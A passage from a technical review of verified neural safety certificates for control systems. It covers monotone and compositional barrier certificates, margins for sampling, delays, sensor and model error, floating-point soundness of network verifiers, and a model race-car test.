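This requires checking two corners, however many variables there are. For example, suppose each variable's next value is 0.9 times the average of all the variables, and V is the largest variable minus 0.8. On the box from 0 to 0.8 along every axis, the top corner moves to 0.72 along every axis, where V = −0.08. That one evaluation proves that the box is invariant in any number of dimensions.

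Alavi and colleagues also relax the invariance condition. They require V ≤ 0 at the next step only when it has held for K steps in a row, rather than whenever it holds now. The certificate must also ensure that V ≤ 0 for the first K steps from every permitted starting state, so that induction still proves V ≤ 0 at every later step.

Their largest case is a network of oscillators based on a power grid model, with 13,659 state variables and K = 2. Training and certification took 787 seconds. A traffic network with 1,000 variables took 542 seconds with K = 50,000, and a model of protein production in cells, also with 1,000 variables, took almost four hours. Two methods that do not use monotonicity could certify a population model with two variables, but neither could certify the three-variable version within 12 hours. The monotone method took 10 seconds on the 100-variable version.

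These benchmarks are unusually favourable, though. In all of them, a state is safe if its largest variable is below a limit, and one branch of the network takes that variable as its input. The unsafe region then needs only one box per variable. Every sample count in the paper equals n + 3K + 1 for n variables, so adding a variable adds only one sample.

Keeping the number of boxes small also depends heavily on a large K. For a traffic example with two variables, four boxes were enough with K = 100. With K = 1, the ordinary invariance condition, the method needed 103,000 boxes, although the system and the certificate were still monotone. The K = 1 count is more than ten times the number of regions that linear bounds needed for any of the two-variable systems above.

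Many robots do not meet the assumptions, because raising a variable can make an unsafe state safe. For example, the cart on the track is unsafe at position −1.1 but safe at position 0 with the same speed. The same happens with any obstacle that a robot can pass. The method also requires a monotone controller, which can never push less as speed rises. This excludes controllers that brake harder at higher speed.

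Alavi and colleagues reply that assuming monotonicity loses little generality, because one can embed any system in a larger monotone one. The usual embedding has twice as many variables, with a lower and an upper limit for each original variable. It therefore tracks a box around the state, and that box can become as loose as the bounds from interval arithmetic. Their benchmarks are already monotone, so they do not test how well the embedding works.

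### Many copies of a small system

A line of 300 vehicles has hundreds of state variables, but each vehicle reacts mainly to its neighbours. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use this to replace one large certificate with a small one for each vehicle. In the sign convention used here, vehicle i has a function V_i of its own state and its neighbours' states, and the condition is

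V_i' ≤ Σ m_ij V_j,

where the sum runs over the vehicle and its neighbours, and m_ij ≥ 0 for every neighbour j. Suppose all the functions start at or below zero, and V_i is the first to reach zero. Its own term in the sum is then zero and the other terms are at most zero, so V_i cannot rise any further. (The case where several reach zero together works the same way.) All the vehicles therefore stay in their safe sets, although the solver has only checked conditions on small groups.

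Each following vehicle has two state variables, its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead. On a workstation with a 24-core processor and two RTX 5090 graphics cards, training and verification took 2,223 seconds for three vehicles and 7,207 seconds for six. The process timed out with 30 vehicles. Zhou and colleagues then reused the controllers and certificates from the three-vehicle case for lines of 30 and 300 vehicles, without verifying them again. The verifier solved problems with at most 12 state variables, while the largest line has 600.

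The theorem as stated in the paper does not justify this reuse. It requires each vehicle in the new line to map to a different vehicle in the verified line, which is impossible when the new line has 300 vehicles and the verified one has three. The idea still works if all vehicles share one controller and one certificate, and the solver has checked the local condition for every possible state of the neighbours. The proof then covers every vehicle in a longer line, provided that the vehicles at the ends are checked separately.

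The certificates also depend on a model error that nobody has bounded everywhere. Zhou and colleagues approximate the dynamics with neural networks and discrete time steps, then add a margin to each condition to cover the error. They take the network's part of the error to be the largest value found on a grid of states, but it could be larger between the grid points. They could have avoided this for the vehicles, because the true equations are linear. The distance changes at the difference between two speeds, and the speed changes at the rate the controller sets.

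## What does the proof leave open once the filter runs on a computer?

Zhou and colleagues add a margin to their conditions because the verified model differs from the real vehicles. A margin can also cover most other differences between a proof and a running filter. A computer reads the sensors at intervals, acts after a short delay, uses an inexact estimate of the state and rounds its numbers. If an engineer can bound these errors and the solver proves the conditions with a large enough margin, the guarantee still holds.

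### Holding the control between samples

A continuous-time proof assumes that the control can change at every instant, but a computer picks a control and holds it for Δt seconds. For the cart on the track, the barrier condition for the unit disc allows full acceleration outwards at (1, 0). If the computer holds that control for 0.1 seconds, the cart ends up at 1.005, off the track.

The checked expression, G(x, u) = ∇V(x)·f(x, u) + αV(x), has to stay at or below zero while the computer holds u constant for Δt seconds. Suppose G has Lipschitz constant L in x, and the state moves at speed at most M. During that time the state moves at most M·Δt, so G rises by at most L·M·Δt. The filter therefore needs a control with G ≤ −L·M·Δt at each sample, and the solver has to prove that every state in the set has one. With L = 4, M = 2 and Δt = 0.01 seconds, G has to be at most −0.08 at each sample.

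Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, prove that this margin works and then derive a smaller one. They allow G to become positive between samples and require only that V stays at or below zero. Let V_k and V'_k be the value of V and its rate of change at the sample, and let A ≥ 0 be an upper bound on the second derivative of V while u is fixed. After t seconds,

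V ≤ V_k + V'_k·t + ½A·t².

The filter requires V'_k ≤ −(γ/Δt)V_k − ½A·Δt, for some γ between 0 and 1. Substituting this gives

V ≤ (1 − γt/Δt)V_k − ½A·t(Δt − t),

and neither term is positive during the step. The margin ½A·Δt is at most half of L·M·Δt, and in their two test problems it was far smaller. The table compares four margins for a vehicle steering around an obstacle and a spacecraft turning its instrument away from the sun. The last two columns give the range of V just below zero that the margin can make unusable, for the best choice of α.

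| Margin | Vehicle, Δt = 0.1 s | Spacecraft, Δt = 0.1 s | Range lost, vehicle, 0.1 s | Range lost, vehicle, 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier exponential bound | 1.3 × 10^50 | 14.2 | 1.2 × 10^42 | 420 |
| L·M·Δt | 570 | 2.9 | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| Largest change in G within one step | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.053 |
| ½A·Δt | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

With the last margin, sampling ten times as often shrinks the lost range by a factor of 100. In a simulation with a 0.3-unit gap between obstacles, the vehicle got through only with filters that used this margin.

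Breeden and colleagues also show how long the time step can be for a given certificate. If H + αV ≤ −m throughout the set, a suitable control exists for every Δt up to the smaller of γ/α and 2m/A. For the tilted ellipse used earlier as a certificate for the cart, with α = 1, m is 0.45 and A is 5.3, so steps of up to 0.17 seconds are safe. The cruder margin, with L = 6.2 and M = 1.4, allows only 0.05 seconds. For the disc, m is zero, so neither result allows a step of any length.

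A ReLU network generally has no such constant L. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, use a condition without derivatives. In the sign convention used here, with a linear rate, it is

V(x_{k+1}) ≤ (1 − γ)V(x_k) − δ,

where x_{k+1} is the state after the computer has held the control for a full step. If the slope of V is at most S, then δ = S·M·Δt keeps V at or below zero during the step as well. ReLU networks have bounded slopes, so this margin exists for them. With γ = 1, it is the forward invariance condition from discrete time with δ subtracted.

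### Violations between discrete steps

Discrete-time proofs already account for the control being held constant between samples, but they cover only the sampling instants. Suppose the cart is at the end of the track, x1 = 1, moving outwards at speed 0.05, and brakes fully for 0.1 seconds. At the next sample it is back at x1 = 1. Both samples meet the constraint, but halfway between them the cart was at 1.00125.

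If h changes at a rate of at most K and h ≤ 0 at both ends of a step, then t seconds into the step h is at most K·t, and at most K(Δt − t) counting back from the next sample. The smaller of these is never more than K·Δt/2, so h can't exceed that between samples. For a robot that moves at up to 2 metres per second, with samples every 0.05 seconds and h measured as a distance, this bound is 5 centimetres. The solver can rule out violations between samples by proving h ≤ −K·Δt/2 throughout the certified set, which amounts to enlarging every obstacle by 5 centimetres and doesn't change the invariance query.

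Tan and colleagues' margin has no factor of a half because they also allow constraints that depend on the control. Such a constraint can jump when the control changes at the start of a step, so only its value at the end of the step gives a bound.

The discrete-time model can itself be inexact. Yang and colleagues compute the double integrator's next position as the current position plus Δt times the current speed. This omits the term ½u·Δt², which is up to 0.005 for the cart with Δt = 0.1, four times the excursion in the example above. They use the same approximation for the robot arm. For a linear system whose control is held constant during each step, the exact formula for the next state is also linear, so it could be encoded in a MILP with almost no extra computation.

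### Delays and wrong state estimates

From the state (0.4, 1), full braking stops the cart at 0.9. If the brakes respond 0.11 seconds late, the cart rolls to 0.51 before braking and stops at 1.01, off the track.

A filter can allow for a known delay by running the model forward through the controls it has sent but that have not yet taken effect, then testing the state in which its next control will act. Here the predicted state is (0.51, 1), where V* = 0.01, so it is already too late. A filter that had used predictions all along would have braked earlier. The induction then applies to the predicted states, and safety during the first delay needs a separate check.

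The invariant set for a continuously updated backup controller may no longer be valid when the controller updates only every Δt seconds, so *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) redefines the set for that case.

If the real rate of change differs from the model's by up to w, the predicted state is off by up to roughly w times the delay, as long as the delay is short. The filter then works from a wrong state, as it does when a sensor is inaccurate.

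*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Bahati, Ong and Ames, 2023) treats a held control as the one the policy would choose at x + e, where x is the current state and e is the sampled state minus x. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π, and a unit of control changes the rate of V by at most λ, the error raises that rate by at most λ·L_π·|e|. The paper applies this only to sampling, but the algebra is the same if e is a sensor error.

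For the disc and the policy u = −x1, λ is 2 and L_π is 1, so a position error of 0.01 adds at most 0.02 to the rate of change of V. The effect can accumulate. If the sensor always reports the cart 0.01 behind its true position in the direction of travel, the radius of the circle that the cart's state follows under this policy grows by 0.02 every half turn. A cart that starts at rest at x1 = 0.9 leaves the track within 19 seconds.

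The policy satisfies the barrier condition inside the disc, but nothing forces V to decrease outside it. Bahati and colleagues therefore assume that the condition also holds slightly outside the set. Then V' ≤ −αV + λ·L_π·|e|, so V can't rise above λ·L_π·|e|/α. They also make the controller push harder, which keeps the system in the original set instead of a slightly larger one.

In discrete time, the solver can treat the sensor error as another unknown and search for a state x and an error e within the sensor's limits such that V(x) ≤ 0 but V(f(x, π(x + e))) > 0. If the policy and dynamics are piecewise linear, MILP can do this exactly, with one extra variable for each inaccurate measurement. The filter also has to leave a margin when it tests proposed actions, because it computes the next state from the same wrong estimate.

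### Bounding the error of a copied model

Yang and colleagues' proofs for nonlinear tasks apply to ReLU networks trained to copy the dynamics. They acknowledge that these copies differ from real robots, but argue that this doesn't affect the benchmark because the copy can be treated as the system under study. The difference does matter for a safety filter on a physical machine, and they train the copies with a mean squared error loss, which doesn't limit the worst error.

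The proof could be extended to the true dynamics f if a solver first proved that the copy N differs from f by at most ε in every component, for all states and controls in the region. The real next state would then be N(x, u) + d, where no component of d exceeds ε in magnitude, and the invariance query could include d as a disturbance. Alternatively, the solver could prove V ≤ −L_V·ε at the predicted next state, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V in the maximum norm. Clement and colleagues suggest a similar Lipschitz margin for their own filter but didn't use one.

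In the one-variable example where the next state is 0.9x, the predicted next state from any point in the set |x| ≤ 0.95 has magnitude at most 0.855. The set therefore remains invariant as long as the copy's prediction is off by no more than 0.095 per step.

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) say in *Neural Abstractions* that they were the first to use neural networks as copies of dynamics with a formally certified error bound. They relied on dReal, which limited the size of the networks. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) avoid dReal by cutting the region into boxes and using a linear approximation with a bounded error in each, as Vertovec and colleagues do for barrier functions. A network verifier then searches for a state where the copy could be off by more than ε. If it finds one, the program evaluates the true equations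 there to check whether the copy really is that far off. If it isn't, the linear approximation was too loose, and the program cuts the box again.

The exact verification method certified all ten systems it was tested on, using networks with three layers of 64 neurons each. The slowest, a seven-dimensional spacecraft system, took 95 seconds. dReal finished only two of the ten within an hour. One of those was a water tank, which took dReal 459 seconds and the exact method 0.56 seconds.

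Yang and colleagues' copies have only two layers of 32 neurons, and the copies of known equations have at most six inputs, counting states and controls. Certified bounds for those tasks therefore look feasible. That reasoning does not extend to the robot dog, because they fitted its model to recorded motion and there are no equations to compare it with.

In another of Mathiesen and colleagues' experiments, a network that predicts 50 steps ahead had a mean squared error of 0.002, but the program found 29 counterexamples with an error above 0.1. It also certified the network on 99.03% of the region. A filter could still use the network if it treated the remaining 0.97% as unsafe.

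All these margins use up the same slack, so they have to be added. For the ellipse, which has a slack of 0.45, sampling every 0.01 seconds uses about 0.03, a state error of 0.01 uses 0.06, and an error of up to 0.1 in the modelled acceleration uses 0.19. The total is 0.28, which is less than 0.45, so the certificate holds. But a certified bound for a network copy covers only its difference from the equations. Worn brakes or a slippery track also change the acceleration, and engineers have to measure those effects on the machine.

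### Rounding, tolerances and bugs

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it were computed in exact arithmetic, but the filter's computer rounds its results. In single precision, a sum of 32 products is off by at most about two millionths of the sum of their absolute values. Bounding this error layer by layer gives one more margin for V, which will usually be small for a value network of the size Yang and colleagues use.

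Without such a margin, the guarantee can fail. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed this for two verifiers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the precision and order of the computer's operations and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, so the problem matters most when the network comes from someone the user doesn't trust.

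Tolerances have also caused trouble in comparisons between verifiers. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a constraint slightly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct if one tool proved the property and another returned a state that broke only a relaxed version of it. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the specification exactly. If the output meets it only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts against another tool's proof. Tools lose 150 points for a wrong result and earn 10 for a correct one. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on how the reference software rounds. A certificate with a margin well above 0.0001 avoids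 such cases.

Margins don't protect against a bug in the verifier. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for bugs with 26 networks that contain 206 planted counterexamples and are trained so that the usual quick searches miss them. A verifier that reports one of these networks as safe must have a bug. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) checks a verifier's bounding rules with a program that either proves a rule sound for networks of any depth or finds an error in it.

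A third approach is to check the verifier's proofs with a simpler program, as Gao and colleagues did with dReal. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the checker built into the verifier Marabou is itself written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes that checker's successor, the first checker for network verification that has been proved correct and has no floating-point error.

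A correct proof about a network still has to fit the argument about the whole system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) connects the two with a language, Vehicle. The user writes the required property of the network once. Vehicle translates it into queries for a solver and into a statement for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The user then proves in the assistant that any network with this property keeps the system safe.

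Daggitt and colleagues' main example is a car in a crosswind that can change by up to 1 unit per step, with a position sensor that can be off by 0.25. The solver proves that as long as the last two readings are at most 3.25 in size, the network's output is within 1.25 of the previous reading minus twice the current one. Substituting this into the equations of motion cancels the old position and velocity. The next position then depends only on the latest change in the wind (at most 1), sensor errors (at most 0.75 together) and the network's deviation (less than 1.25). The car is therefore less than 3 units from the centre of the road, so its next reading is at most 3.25 and the solver's result applies again. Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof in four proof assistants. They also proved a medical device with a neural controller safe in continuous time, which they believe is the first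 such result in a general-purpose proof assistant.

### A filter on a model race car

Clement and colleagues tested their certificate as a safety filter on RoboRacer, a one-tenth-scale race car. Their guarantee holds only if the car starts in the certified set and the verified model of the backup policy exactly matches the real dynamics within that set. They note that model errors affect only the backup branch, since the filter tests the nominal controller's actions with the known dynamics. On a real car, no one knows the dynamics exactly, so either branch can fail.

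The verified model tracks the car's sideways offset from its path, its heading error, and the free room on each side. For each metre driven, the offset changes by the heading error, and the heading error changes by u, with |u| ≤ 0.31. This is the cart's double integrator with distance in place of time, in steps of 5 centimetres. From the largest permitted heading error, 0.40 radians, the car drifts 0.26 metres sideways over the 1.3 metres it needs to straighten out. The model keeps the free room constant, but on a track, an obstacle that comes into view can remove that room in a single step and put the car outside the certified set.

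The simulation disturbed the perceived free room and heading and delayed steering by 0.11 seconds. In that time, a car at 2 metres per second covers more than four of the model's steps. The filter handled the delay by prediction, as described above, and the car braked if the predicted state was outside the certified set. The proof doesn't cover braking, because the model doesn't include speed and braking doesn't change the path per metre driven. In practice, braking helps because the car can stop before it reaches the obstacle.

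| Controller | Runs with a collision | Steps with intervention | Mean smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5 of 5 | 0% | −0.067 m |
| Backup policy alone | 4 of 5 | 100% | −0.041 m |
| Filter | 0 of 5 | 58% | 0.679 m |

The backup policy's collisions are the most informative result about the proof. The solver had proved that this policy, on its own, keeps the modelled car safe from every state in the certified set. If the proof is correct, the car in each of the four runs with a collision either started outside the set or behaved differently from the model. The changing free room is a likely cause, since the backup policy only steers towards the middle of the corridor, but the delay and the disturbances could also have contributed.

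The filter's success therefore can't be credited to the proof alone. The filter used the same backup policy in the same kind of conditions, but it could also brake, and its nominal controller followed planned paths around the obstacles. The intervention rate doesn't separate braking from steering. A run with the planner and the brakes but no certificate would show how much the certificate added.

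Five runs of each controller are enough to suggest that the filter is better than the other two controllers. If the filter were no better than the backup policy, there would be a 5 in 210 (2.4%) chance that all four collisions in their ten combined runs happened under the backup policy. The corresponding chance for the nominal controller is 1 in 252 (0.4%).

Clement and colleagues put the certificate on a physical car, which drove around six obstacles on a previously unseen track. Its five runs without a collision don't show that collisions are rare, since a filter that let the car collide in 45% of runs would still complete five in a row without a collision 5% of the time. The clearance also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.677 metres, so in at least one run the car must have come within 0.38 metres of an obstacle. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs end in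 a collision would take 299 independent runs without one, and the result would hold only for similar tracks, obstacles and disturbances.
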